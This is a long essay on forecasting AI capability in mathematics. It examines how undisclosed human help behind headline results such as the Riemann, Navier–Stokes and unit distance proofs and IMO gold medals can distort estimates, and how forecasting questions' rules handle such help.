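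OpenAI does acknowledge a smaller kind of help. The Pioneer reports in *OpenAI's maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026) that OpenAI began its effort on 1 September after hearing rumours that someone had resolved two Millennium problems. Such a rumour is information even though it contains no mathematics. Someone who knows that a problem has just been solved has good reason to spend a large computing budget on it that might otherwise have gone elsewhere.

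### The unit distance conjecture

OpenAI's result of 20 May 2026 also used old mathematics, but experts agreed that the advance was important. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart.

A square grid gives many pairs of points one unit apart. If neighbouring points are one unit apart, each point in a large grid has four others at that distance, which makes about 2n pairs. If the grid shrinks so that the unit equals √5 grid steps, each point has eight others one unit away, because 5 = 1² + 2² and a move of one step and two steps can go in eight directions. At √65 there are 16, because 65 is a sum of two squares in two ways, 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², and the total rises to about 8n pairs. By choosing the distance well as n grows, Erdős obtained about n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs for some constant c. The extra part of the exponent shrinks very slowly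 towards zero as n increases. He conjectured that no arrangement does fundamentally better, so the exponent approaches 1 even for the best arrangements.

OpenAI's model disproved this by finding arrangements whose exponent stays above 1 by a fixed amount however large n becomes. The points of a square grid correspond to the Gaussian integers, which are numbers a + bi where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced these with much larger number systems from a "class field tower", a sequence in which each system extends the one before. Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich showed in the 1960s that some of these towers never end, and the model's construction uses their argument.

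The ingredients were at least 60 years old, but they came from algebraic number theory, a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to this problem. Most mathematicians had also believed Erdős was right. The model had no nearly complete proof to finish, and the literature would have steered it away from looking for a counterexample.

Nine mathematicians, including Bloom, checked and explained the proof in a companion paper. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, wrote there that if a human had submitted it to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the most selective journals in the field, "I would have recommended acceptance without any hesitation". Jacob Tsimerman called it "a really impressive piece of work". Both have links to OpenAI. Gowers had co-written the 2025 report on GPT-5 with OpenAI staff, and in July Tsimerman announced that he was leaving academia for a job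 at OpenAI.

Other people's use of the method is better evidence because it does not depend on anyone's opinion. Within days, mathematicians were using related techniques on other important problems. Four of them, again including Bloom, disproved a version of Erdős's sum-product conjecture, which concerns how quickly a set of numbers must grow when its members are added or multiplied. Within weeks, people had also substantially improved the original result, though the exact answer to Erdős's question is still unknown. The unit distance result counts as a new idea if the test is whether others can use it, but someone who reserves the term for concepts with no precedent would call it an unusually good combination of existing ideas.

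### Fields with less literature to build on

People who discount these results argue that inherited work inflates a model's apparent capability. When a human solves a problem that has been open since 1946, readers assume the solver did most of the thinking. If they assume the same of a model that did only the last tenth, it looks ten times as capable as it is. The supply of nearly finished work may also be limited, so a model that mostly completes other people's research programmes could produce a burst of results and then slow down.

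One defense of machine results that rely on earlier human work is that human mathematicians also build on earlier work, as Buckmaster and Alpöge did when they started from the research of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. The last tenth of a proof may also be the hardest part, as Balaban's successors learned. Models also contribute new ideas as well as using existing ones, as the sum-product result demonstrates. This defense is convincing for forecasts about well-studied parts of mathematics, because models will still have the literature to use on the next problem.

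A model that can choose among thousands of published techniques might do far worse in a field with only a handful, such as a new experimental science. Human experts also do worse in such fields, but they can sometimes build a field's first tools. Successes in number theory are weak evidence about whether models can do the same.

Data on where mathematicians use AI seem at first to support this doubt. Jin, Ke and Sui (2026), in *The Gold Rush in AI4Math*, examined 32,944 mathematics papers posted between March and August 2026 and counted those whose authors disclosed a substantive contribution from AI. The average was 5.2%, but fields varied widely:

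| Field | Papers | Share with substantive AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Metric geometry | 305 | 13.1% |
| Combinatorics | 3,382 | 11.7% |
| Number theory | 1,698 | 8.0% |
| Partial differential equations | 3,035 | 2.2% |
| Symplectic geometry | 167 | 2.4% |
| Numerical analysis | 2,195 | 1.9% |

However, the size of a field's literature does not explain this pattern. Partial differential equations and numerical analysis are among the largest fields and have some of the lowest rates, while metric geometry is small and has the highest. The number of recent papers is only a crude measure of how much a model can draw on. Jin and colleagues also warn that habits of disclosure and the interests of early users may explain some of the differences. Problems in combinatorics may be easier to state in full and to check. Raju's physics questions are also inconclusive, since their answers were unpublished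 but theoretical physics has an enormous literature.

A better test would give the same model the same budget on problems of similar difficulty, some from fields with many published techniques and some from fields with few. Until someone runs that test, forecasters have good reason to expect rapid progress on well-studied open problems, but much weaker reason to expect the same pace in fields that people have barely begun to study.

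## How a headline distorts an estimate of capability

Hidden help misleads forecasters through the conclusions they draw from a headline. Someone who reads that an AI system has proved a conjecture, and then expects unaided AI mathematicians sooner, is relying on four premises:

1. The result is as good and as new as the announcement claims.
2. The system produced it.
3. The system had no decisive help, meaning help without which it would probably have failed.
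4. The system could succeed again on similar tasks.

The conclusion is that AI will do such work unaided earlier than the reader had thought. Each kind of hidden help weakens a particular premise:

| Premise | Help that weakens it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The result is as announced | Repair, or an existing solution presented as new | The ten "unsolved" Erdős problems of October 2025, which had published solutions |
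| The system produced it | Substitution | Presto's drive-through orders, which workers typed in |
| It had no decisive help | Expert prompts, tailor-made tests, steering, an expert who picks the correct output | The test that Carlini built when his sixteen agents got stuck on the Linux kernel |
| It could succeed again | Selection of problems or attempts, or a nearly complete solution in the literature | OpenAI's ten results of August 2026, published without the number of problems tried |

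A reader who thinks each of the four premises is 90% likely, given the ones before it, should put the chance that all four are true at only about 66%.

A false premise leaves the conclusion unsupported, but the conclusion may still be true. Sceptics overlook this when they learn that a person steered a run and infer that the system could not have managed alone. Enthusiasts can also go wrong, even when all four premises are true, because forecasters should move a date only if the result came earlier than they expected. A forecaster who had expected a model to disprove the unit distance conjecture in 2026 had no reason to change any dates when one did.

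### An illustrative Bayesian calculation

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change in belief. The numbers here are invented. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that a system can do a certain task unaided, and then a company announces that it has done the task. If the system has the ability, the chance of such a headline is 90%. If it lacks the ability and nobody could have helped it, the chance is 5%, which allows for luck and honest mistakes. The probability that the system has the ability is now

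0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.18 / 0.22 ≈ 82%

Now suppose that a company could get the same headline by giving a weaker system help and leaving that out of the announcement. This raises the chance of the headline without the ability from 5% to 45%, and the result becomes

0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.45) = 0.18 / 0.54 ≈ 33%

Of 100 such systems, 20 would have the ability, and 18 of those would produce headlines. Of the 80 that lack it, four would produce headlines in the first case and 36 in the second. In the second case, two out of three headlines would therefore be misleading, and the forecaster could not tell which ones.

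The headline is still evidence in the second case, since it raises the probability from 20% to 33%. It would provide no evidence only if systems with and without the ability were equally likely to produce it. Hidden help also matters less to someone who was already fairly confident. Starting from 60%, the two calculations give 96% and 75%. A forecaster who has followed the nearly unaided results of late 2026 might reasonably start at 60% for a well-studied branch of mathematics.

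Sceptics and enthusiasts mostly disagree about where the true figure lies between 5% and 45%, and it varies from case to case. For most of OpenAI's October release, it should be near 5%, at least for judging whether the model can sometimes solve open problems alone, because one prompt produced almost every result. For the Jacobian counterexample, it depends on prompts that outsiders haven't seen.

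### How many months the error is worth

Forecasters usually want a date as well as a probability. Suppose that the longest task a system can do unaided doubles every d months, and that hidden help lets it do tasks k times as long. A reader who doesn't know about the help will think the system has already reached a level that it will reach alone only after its ability has grown by a factor of k. That takes log2(k) doublings, so the reader's date is too early by

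d × log2(k) months

For example, a system might do two-hour tasks alone but complete an eight-hour task with an expert's help. The help multiplies the task length by four, which is two doublings. If the length of task the system can do alone doubles every five months, it will reach eight hours in ten months. A reader whose headline leaves out the expert thinks the system can do eight-hour tasks alone today.

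METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, has measured d for software tasks, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR first estimates how long each task takes a skilled professional, usually by paying people to attempt it. An AI agent then tries each task six times without human help, and METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take a person two hours, and the agent usually finishes them several times faster.

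In January 2026 METR (2026) re-estimated the trend with 228 tasks. The doubling time depends on how far back the trend goes:

| Trend since | Doubling time | Error if k = 2 | Error if k = 4 | Error if k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 6 months | 13 months | 21 months |
| 2023 | 131 days | 4 months | 9 months | 14 months |
| 2024 | 89 days | 3 months | 6 months | 10 months |

The same amount of hidden help throws an estimate off by fewer months when progress is faster, and progress may have sped up again since January. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a METR team studied Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October 2026 and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to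 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. If time horizons also began growing twice as fast, doubling about every 45 days instead of every 89, a k of 4 would throw the estimate off by only about three months.

### What the formula assumes

The formula treats help as a fixed multiplier, k. This multiplier cannot be estimated from METR's data because METR's agents work alone. Measuring it would require running the same tasks with and without the helper, and even then the value for one problem might not apply to the next. For example, a hint about the form of the Jacobian counterexample could have removed most of the work on that problem but would be useless for any other conjecture.

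If k stays the same across milestones, a forecaster who plots them will get the growth rate right and make every date too early by the same amount. A change in k causes a larger error. Suppose a system's unaided horizon is one hour today and four hours ten months from now, doubling every five months. If hidden help quadruples only the second figure, the horizon will appear to grow from one hour to 16, doubling every two and a half months. The forecaster will then expect a 256-hour horizon ten months after the second milestone, but reaching it unaided will take 30 months. The error is 20 months, twice what the formula gives, because the forecaster has misjudged both the starting point and the growth rate.

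Hidden help can also make progress look slower than it was. If it quadruples only the first figure, the horizon will appear to be four hours on both dates, and the forecaster will think progress has stopped. Anyone who compares the heavily edited or steered milestones of earlier years with the nearly unaided ones of late 2026 risks this mistake.

The formula also assumes that every doubling is equally hard. Fithian (2026) tested this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people two minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes, but above 30 minutes the difficulty rises steadily with each doubling. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are a factor of ten. Help that took a model from five minutes to 20 would have distorted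 a forecast less than the formula implies. The problem is smaller for recent models, whose horizons are well above 30 minutes.

A doubling time d for software may not apply to other fields. Epoch AI found a clear acceleration in several measures of AI capability since 2024, but warns that tasks whose answers are harder to check may not have sped up as much. If d is longer in those fields, the same help produces a larger error in months. An expert also often has to judge which output is good in those fields, so k may be larger too.

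The time horizons themselves could be off by a factor about as large as a plausible k. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for errors in the human times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, but an error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Under the formula, that equals about five months at 131 days per doubling. In March 2026 METR (2026) described a correction that had cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and earlier ones by less, so the doubling times it published in January were probably slightly too short. METR also calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and it had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more.

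The choice of tasks can matter more than any of this. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style horizons, inferred from models' general benchmark scores, with data from OpenAI and Google on models' work inside those companies. At an 80% success rate, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. If 33 were a value of k, the formula would give an error of nearly two years at 131 days per doubling. This gap, however, involves no hidden human help on the benchmarks. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while real research is messier. Naam also reports that the gap is widening. If so, the two horizons grow at different rates, and no single d could convert one into the other.

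### How people judge AI's share of their own work

People who worked with an AI system can be sincerely wrong about how much difference it made, so their answers might mislead a reader who suspects hidden human help. In 2025 METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers who maintained large open-source projects. The programmers listed 246 tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools for each one. Beforehand, the programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut the time by 20%. But the tasks with AI took 19% longer, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

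The programmers were judging AI's effect on their speed, which differs from judging who contributed what to a result. But the two are related, because someone who thinks AI saved a fifth of their time when it saved none is crediting AI with work they did themselves. The programmers were also experts describing work they had just finished, whereas someone who sees only a headline has much less information.

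The trial used the AI tools of early 2025. That August, METR tried to update it with 57 programmers, including ten from the first study, and it reported the results in February 2026 (METR, 2026). Tasks with AI took the returning programmers 18% less time, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. They took the newcomers 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no effect.

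METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some programmers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, probably the ones where it helped most. One participant finished none of the tasks for which METR had forbidden AI. The cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made people choosier as well. Programmers who ran several agents at once struggled to report how long each task had taken.

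Participants in the first study overestimated AI's help, and the second study's measurements probably underestimated it. METR believes AI was probably speeding programmers up more by early 2026 than a year before, but says its data are only very weak evidence of how much. *METR's developer productivity research* (2026), a blog post, corrects claims then circulating online that left out this caution and said the new research had shown an 18% productivity boost.

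Programmers still had some idea of where AI would help, even if they could not say how much. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) found a speed-up of 6% across the whole follow-up but 12% on tasks where programmers had predicted large savings from AI.

AI companies also rely on their employees' judgement. Anthropic used a staff survey in its February 2026 risk report, but METR (2026) concluded that the results provided little evidence about the overall risk. Its reasons included the small sample, the framing of the questions and its own experience that well-calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get. A laboratory's statement that its staff gave a model "limited" help deserves some of the same doubt, even if everyone involved is honest.

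### When estimates are too low

Forecasters can also underestimate what AI can do alone, sometimes because of weak elicitation. In early 2025 OpenAI reported that its o3-mini model solved 32% of the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics, with a programming tool. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, measured 11% with its own harness. It suggested that OpenAI might have used a better harness, more computing power or a different subset of the problems. Someone who saw only the lower score would have underestimated what the model could do when its developer ran it.

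Suppose the forecaster in the Bayesian example, who starts with a 20% probability that the system is capable, instead learns that it failed an outside test. If a capable system passes the test 90% of the time and an incapable one 5%, that probability falls to about 3%. If weak elicitation means that even a capable system passes just 40% of the time, it falls only to about 14%. A forecaster who ignores weak elicitation will treat the failure as much stronger evidence than it is.

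Changing the harness does not always matter this much. When METR moved its tests to new software, the time horizon of GPT-4o, an older model, fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 minutes to 164. On METR's enlarged set of tasks, the two harnesses gave nearly the same results.

Public data also leave out models that companies have not released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress had continued at its old rate, apart from one jump with Claude Mythos. He thinks that argument is untenable once internal models are included, which gives a pace about 1.9 times the earlier one. Outsiders can check little of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted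 most of what METR found most informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but says those models may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Even specialists with good data can be too cautious. In January 2026, when the longest time horizon was about five hours, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted that it would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, though the estimate was very uncertain, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In March, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecasts for software already looked much too conservative. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues were warning in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities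 are improving rapidly* (2026) that capabilities were also becoming harder to measure.

If hidden help inflates an estimate by a factor of k and weak elicitation shrinks it by a factor of u, the net error is d × log2(k/u) months, where d is the doubling time in months. With k = 4 and u = 2, half the error remains. With u = 4 it disappears, and with a larger u the forecast date is too late. But the two biases often affect different sources, so someone who relies on one kind of source can't assume that they cancel. A company preparing a milestone has a strong incentive to elicit its model well and may also help it, while an outside tester may elicit poorly and give no help. Someone who reads only announcements will therefore probably overestimate capability, and someone who looks only at outside tests of public models will probably underestimate it.

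### Temporary help and joint work

For moderate values of k, the formula gives errors of months rather than decades. This partly supports the objection that software replaces human help so quickly that the error hardly matters. An error of nine months is trivial in a forecast about 2045 but serious in a forecast about next year, and some forecasts are now that short. Mowshowitz describes a naive extrapolation that puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself, less than a year away.

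The reply is also weaker for help that the model becomes able to replace more slowly than it improves overall. An expert's idea for a new approach might take many doublings to replace. If the model gets better at inventing approaches more slowly than at carrying them out, a forecast based on the doubling time for software tasks will underestimate how long the model will need the expert.

Many forecasts concern what people and AI can do together, and for those the human share doesn't matter. A bank that wants to know when its encryption will be unsafe should care about what an attacker with a model can do, whether or not the model could do it alone. The same is true of forecasts about the speed of AI research. The METR team tentatively attributed about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration to AI assistance, although people still worked there. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used Anthropic's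 report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of research, so this does not mean eight times as much research, but he calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output, assuming the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree with him.

The first result from a team of a specialist and an AI system can still mislead anyone who wants to know how far the effects will spread, because its headline could be identical to the one for an unaided system's first result. If the specialist works 1,800 hours a year and each result needs 20 of those hours, the team can produce at most 90 results a year, however cheap computing becomes. A system that needs no specialist can produce as many as its owner can pay for and check.

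### How announcements move forecasts

Announcements and reports move forecasts, sometimes a long way, as with the betting odds on P versus NP after the Riemann proof. According to Mowshowitz, METR's report on Anthropic led many people to expect advanced AI sooner, though he had not expected it to surprise them.

New evidence can also lower expectations. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, the AI safety researcher ryan_greenblatt (2025) writes that he had seen reasonably strong arguments that progress in 2025 would be very fast, with time horizons perhaps reaching eight hours by August. After OpenAI released GPT-5, measured horizons were doubling about every 135 days, and he concluded that progress was somewhat faster than before but without any very large jumps. He later expected too little. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by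 only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, well below METR's estimate for Anthropic.

None of these cases isolates the effect of hidden human help. The Riemann news combined a famous proof, a new model and a gifted mathematician, and traders may have responded to any of them. METR's report concerned a company's rate of progress, which no single headline could have inflated. Researchers could measure the effect directly by randomly assigning forecasters to read either a milestone's headline alone or the headline with a full account of what people did, then asking both groups when AI will do the same work unaided.

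## Making forecasts when the human share is unknown

Forecasters often have to give a probability before anyone publishes the prompts or transcripts behind a milestone, and sometimes nobody ever does. How much this matters depends on the question's resolution criteria, the written rules for settling it. Some criteria allow unlimited human help, while under others a single hint changes the answer from Yes to No.

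### What the rules let people do

Forecasting sites have several questions about AI solving a Millennium Prize problem, and their rules treat human help differently. On Manifold, where people bet with play money, *Will some Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI before 2032?* counts a solution only if the AI is "credited as the principal solver, not merely as a tool assisting human mathematicians". Another Manifold question, *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?*, lets people design, train and prompt the model as long as they add "no new mathematical insights". Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) specifies independence in its title.

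Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis would fail the rule about insights, because he had the idea that set Claude on the right path. The result under the "principal solver" rule is unclear, since a judge could choose either him or the model that did most of the work near the end.

The Navier–Stokes result comes closer to a Yes under both rules, but descriptions of it differ. OpenAI wrote that an internal system had produced the proof. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) points out that the paper acknowledges mathematicians and AI models working together. According to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026), several mathematicians coordinated the agents but did not contribute as subject experts. All three descriptions could be accurate. Someone settling the question would still need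 the prompts to decide whether the coordination included a mathematical insight.

No forecasting site seems to have had a public dispute in 2026 over whether human help should change how a bet is settled. The argument over Navier–Stokes was about credit, though many of the same facts would determine the outcome of a bet.

The wording also affects the forecasts. In response to *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020), Metaculus users put the chance at 38% in November 2025. At the time, their median date was September 2031 for the next solution by anyone and June 2035 for a peer-reviewed solution by an AI operating independently. The earlier date also covers solutions by people alone, the later one includes the wait for a journal, and only 20 people had forecast the later one, so the gap of nearly four years shouldn't be read as the time AI needs to learn to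 work without people.

### The olympiad bet

The best-documented example is a bet about whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano put the chance at under 8%, while Eliezer Yudkowsky put it above 16%.

Yudkowsky and Christiano staked reputation instead of money on whether an AI would win gold. Yudkowsky had given it a probability of 16% and Christiano 8%, so if an AI won, an observer who had trusted them equally should trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano. If no AI won, Christiano's weight relative to Yudkowsky's should rise by a factor of 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1. Christiano conceded that neither of them had thought about the question carefully, so observers could also reasonably change their minds very little.

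A Manifold question on the bet, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, settles as Yes "if either Eliezer or Paul acknowledge that an AI has succeeded". That left every decision about human help to two people. Christiano later explained in a comment how he would judge a result:

- People may translate the problems into a formal language, provided that the translation would not help a human contestant. If a problem asks for a number, the AI has to find it.
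- The AI has the same four and a half hours per session as the contestants.
- The AI may write many proofs and pick one to submit. A developer may not run a hundred systems and report whichever wins gold.
- Nobody may adjust the system after seeing the problems.
- The developer may grade the answers itself, if the grading looks defensible.

These rules deal with most of the ways people can help unnoticed. They still allow some selection, because a hundred companies could each make one attempt and a single gold would settle the bet. The bet was therefore about whether any system would win gold, which is a much weaker claim than that a typical system could.

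Google DeepMind came close to gold in 2024. Its AlphaProof system, together with a geometry program, solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points, one short. Staff had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and the system took up to three days on some of them. With one more point, it would have met a loose standard such as "an AI scores gold" but still failed Christiano's rules because it took too long. The hand translation probably would not have broken those rules. Christiano had worried about nearly this outcome, in which a specialised theorem prover wins gold in a year when 28 points are enough.

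In 2025 models from OpenAI and Google both scored 35 points at the International Math Olympiad, exactly enough for gold. OpenAI's model worked from the official problem statements in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access, according to the announcement quoted in Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*. OpenAI had three former medallists grade the answers. The olympiad's graders marked Google's answers, so Google could call its result official, Willison reports in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*.

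The Manifold market *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad* had simpler rules for 2025. They applied the human time limits, barred internet access, allowed unlimited computing and required that reliable publications report the result within a month. They did not specify how many answers an AI could submit. One user hoped the limit would be one per problem, as it is for people. Another replied that a system writing formal proofs could make a billion attempts because a program checks them, but that a system writing prose would get only one because nobody would read ten.

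Polymarket, where people bet real money, had a question with a much looser first sentence. *AI wins math olympiad in 2025* would settle as Yes if "any AI gets a gold medal". But the sources for settling it were two competitions with their own conditions, the IMO Grand Challenge and the AIMO Prize. The Grand Challenge required developers to release the AI as open source before the contest, which Yudkowsky in 2021 called a "foolish little real-world obstacle" that could hide a real ability. Neither OpenAI nor Google had released its model.

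The results would settle like this under each wording. The AlphaProof column assumes that it had scored the extra point.

| Wording | AlphaProof, 2024, with one more point | Google, 2025 | OpenAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "An AI scores gold" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Christiano's rules | No, too slow | Yes | Yes, if its grading is defensible |
| Manifold's rules for 2025 | No, too slow | Yes | Yes |
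| Contest time limits and official graders | No, too slow | Yes | No |
| The public could already use the system | No | No | No |
| Polymarket's two named sources | No | Priced as No | Priced as No |

After OpenAI's announcement, the price on the Manifold question about the bet rose to 93%. Near the end of the year, "Yes" on Polymarket was priced at 0.1%, in a market that had traded about $1 million. Anyone who took either price as an estimate of what AI could do, without reading the rules, could have been badly wrong. How the forecasters are judged also depends on the rules. Yudkowsky's weight doubles under Christiano's rules, while Christiano's would rise by a tenth under Polymarket's wording.

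Polymarket reused the same wording the next year in *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026*, and "Yes" traded at about 82 cents in June. Traders may have expected an open-source model to win gold or a more generous reading of the rules. Either could explain the price, which was weak evidence of both because only about $6,000 had been traded.

### Splitting one question into four

A question such as "Will AI be able to do mathematical research by the end of 2028?" mixes several events that could happen years apart. A forecaster can ask about them separately:

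| Forecast | Event to forecast, by 31 December 2028 |
|---|---|
| First success with expert help | Someone solves a Millennium Prize problem that was open at the end of 2026, using AI for a necessary step and any amount of human help |
| First unaided success | An AI system solves one from the official statement, with no human message after the first prompt |
| Success rate on a fixed set | A publicly available system solves at least 30 of 100 open problems that outsiders draw at random from new papers, with one run per problem and at most $1,000 per run |
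| Routine use by non-experts | At least half of 200 randomly chosen engineers without a mathematics degree use AI to answer a new mathematical question from their work, and specialists later find the answer correct |

A forecast that allows human help also counts unaided successes, so its probability can't be lower than that of a forecast that counts only unaided ones. If a forecaster gives a 50% chance that AI will solve such a problem by a certain date, with or without help, and a 35% chance that it will do so unaided, the 15-point difference is the chance that it will have done so only with help. Someone who thinks human help hardly matters should give the two events nearly equal probabilities.

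The success rate could reach 30% without anyone solving another Millennium problem, because most open problems are far easier. Routine use could also lag well behind the success rate, since an engineer has to state the question properly and notice when the model has answered a different question.

*Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025), a small Manifold question, shows the benefit of splitting questions. It resolved No on 29 July, days after the two companies announced their golds. From this and the main question together, readers could tell that the ability existed inside laboratories but that outsiders could not yet use it.

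### A model question

The "principal solver" question could be rewritten to cover only unaided work: "Will an AI system solve a Millennium Prize problem from its official statement before 2032?" Its rules might be:

1. Lean accepts the proof, and two mathematicians with no ties to the developer confirm that the formal statement matches the official one.
2. Within 90 days, the developer publishes every message that people sent to the system during the run, and every change they made to the harness.
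3. People may choose the problem, set the computing budget, tell the system to continue, and pass its own results from one copy to another.
4. The run counts as assisted if a person supplies a method, lemma, construction or intermediate problem that is not in the official statement.
5. If the developer doesn't publish the record, the result counts only for a companion question that allows human help. This question stays open until its deadline.

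The fifth rule follows Christiano's approach to missing information. He planned to assume that a system had taken too long if its developer would not say how long it had run and its design seemed to benefit from a very large computing budget. A default like this gives developers a reason to disclose and lets someone settle the question without guessing.

The Riemann proof would count as assisted under rule 4. Navier–Stokes is harder to classify. OpenAI's staff had set the agents some easier problems, including a version for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. They later gave the agents' solution to the copies working on Navier–Stokes. Rule 3 allows staff to pass on the solution, but rule 4 excludes the Euler problem if they posed it as a step towards Navier–Stokes. If they posed it as a separate target, the run may still count as unaided. People could argue about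 which of these staff did, but the original prompts could probably settle it.

### Updating on a headline

When a new result appears and the record is incomplete, a forecaster can still make a provisional update:

1. Write down the exact ability that the forecast depends on.
2. List the points at which people might have helped.
3. For each, estimate a range for the chance that the system would have succeeded without that help, assuming it also did without the kinds of help already considered.
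4. Multiply the low ends together, then the high ends.
5. Use the resulting range to adjust the forecast now.
6. Name the disclosure or rerun that would narrow the range, and write down in advance how much each outcome would change the forecast.

For Navier–Stokes, suppose the relevant ability is solving a problem of this difficulty from the official statement, with the same computing budget. OpenAI has published enough about its run for a forecaster to list the main kinds of possible help. The percentages here are illustrative guesses:

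| Possible help | What is unknown | Chance of success without it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff gave different versions of the problem to different groups of agents | Very little, since the official statement lists the versions and a script could assign them | 95–100% |
| Staff set the Euler problem and passed on its solution | Whether the agents would have tried it by themselves | 60–90% |
| Staff moved agents to Navier–Stokes and had Codex combine the groups' most useful insights | How much mathematical judgement went into the instructions | 70–95% |
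| The model may have learned from data on Buckmaster and Alpöge's use of OpenAI's products | Whether it did, and whether that made any difference | 90–99% |

The last row has a high range because OpenAI strengthened its denial. It first wrote that it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's usage had helped improve its models. A day later it told the New York Times that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months could not have influenced the system in any way, as Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* reports. That statement doesn't cover all of the pair's work on the problem, which lasted about a year, but it does cover August, when they made their main progress.

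Multiplying the low ends gives about 36%, and multiplying the high ends gives about 85%. That is a wide range, but it has a smaller effect on the forecast than one might expect. Suppose the question is whether an AI will solve another Millennium problem unaided before 2029, and the forecaster had put the chance at 30% before the announcement. If the September run would have succeeded without help, the forecaster now thinks it is 70%. If the help was decisive, it is still 40%, because even an assisted solution was a surprise. Weighting these by the range gives

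0.36 × 70% + 0.64 × 40% ≈ 51%

at the low end and about 65% at the high end. The forecaster can therefore move from 30% to somewhere near 58% straight away. Waiting for the full record before changing anything would leave the forecast too low under every assumption in the table.

The prompts would be the most useful thing to disclose, and OpenAI says it offered to show them to Buckmaster and Alpöge. The forecaster might decide beforehand to change the forecast to 67% if the prompts contain no mathematics beyond the official statement and the agents' own results, and to 45% if a person suggested the method.

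A rerun would have to use the model and the stored copy of the internet from September, since the solution is now public. It would also be expensive, as Daily Baltic gives an estimate of at least $10 million for the original computing and electricity. Repeating only the Euler problem would cost much less. Nearly 100 agents worked on it for about 50 hours, or 5,000 agent-hours, whereas 10,000 agents working for 88 hours would use 880,000. Several such reruns, each starting from only the problem statement, would show how reliably the system could take the step that led staff to concentrate on Navier–Stokes.

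Evidence of a result sometimes appears before the announcement. Mowshowitz describes a forecast in which Claude gave the Riemann hypothesis a 0.05% chance of being solved within 40 days and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. Claude later identified its biggest mistake as not considering why someone was asking. An oddly specific question about a famous problem can mean that somebody has already solved it.

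### The costs of strict rules

Strict rules can keep a forecasting question open long after the event. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the Millennium prizes, regards the Riemann proof as historic but won't pay until mathematicians understand it and broadly accept it, and a check in Lean is not enough, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026). Acceptance may take a while, because the proof fills more than 250,000 pages and Alpöge had not shared a formal paper when he announced it, as Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*. OpenAI doesn't intend to claim the Navier–Stokes prize. A question that depends on the prize could therefore stay open for years, and a reader could wrongly conclude that the problem is unsolved.

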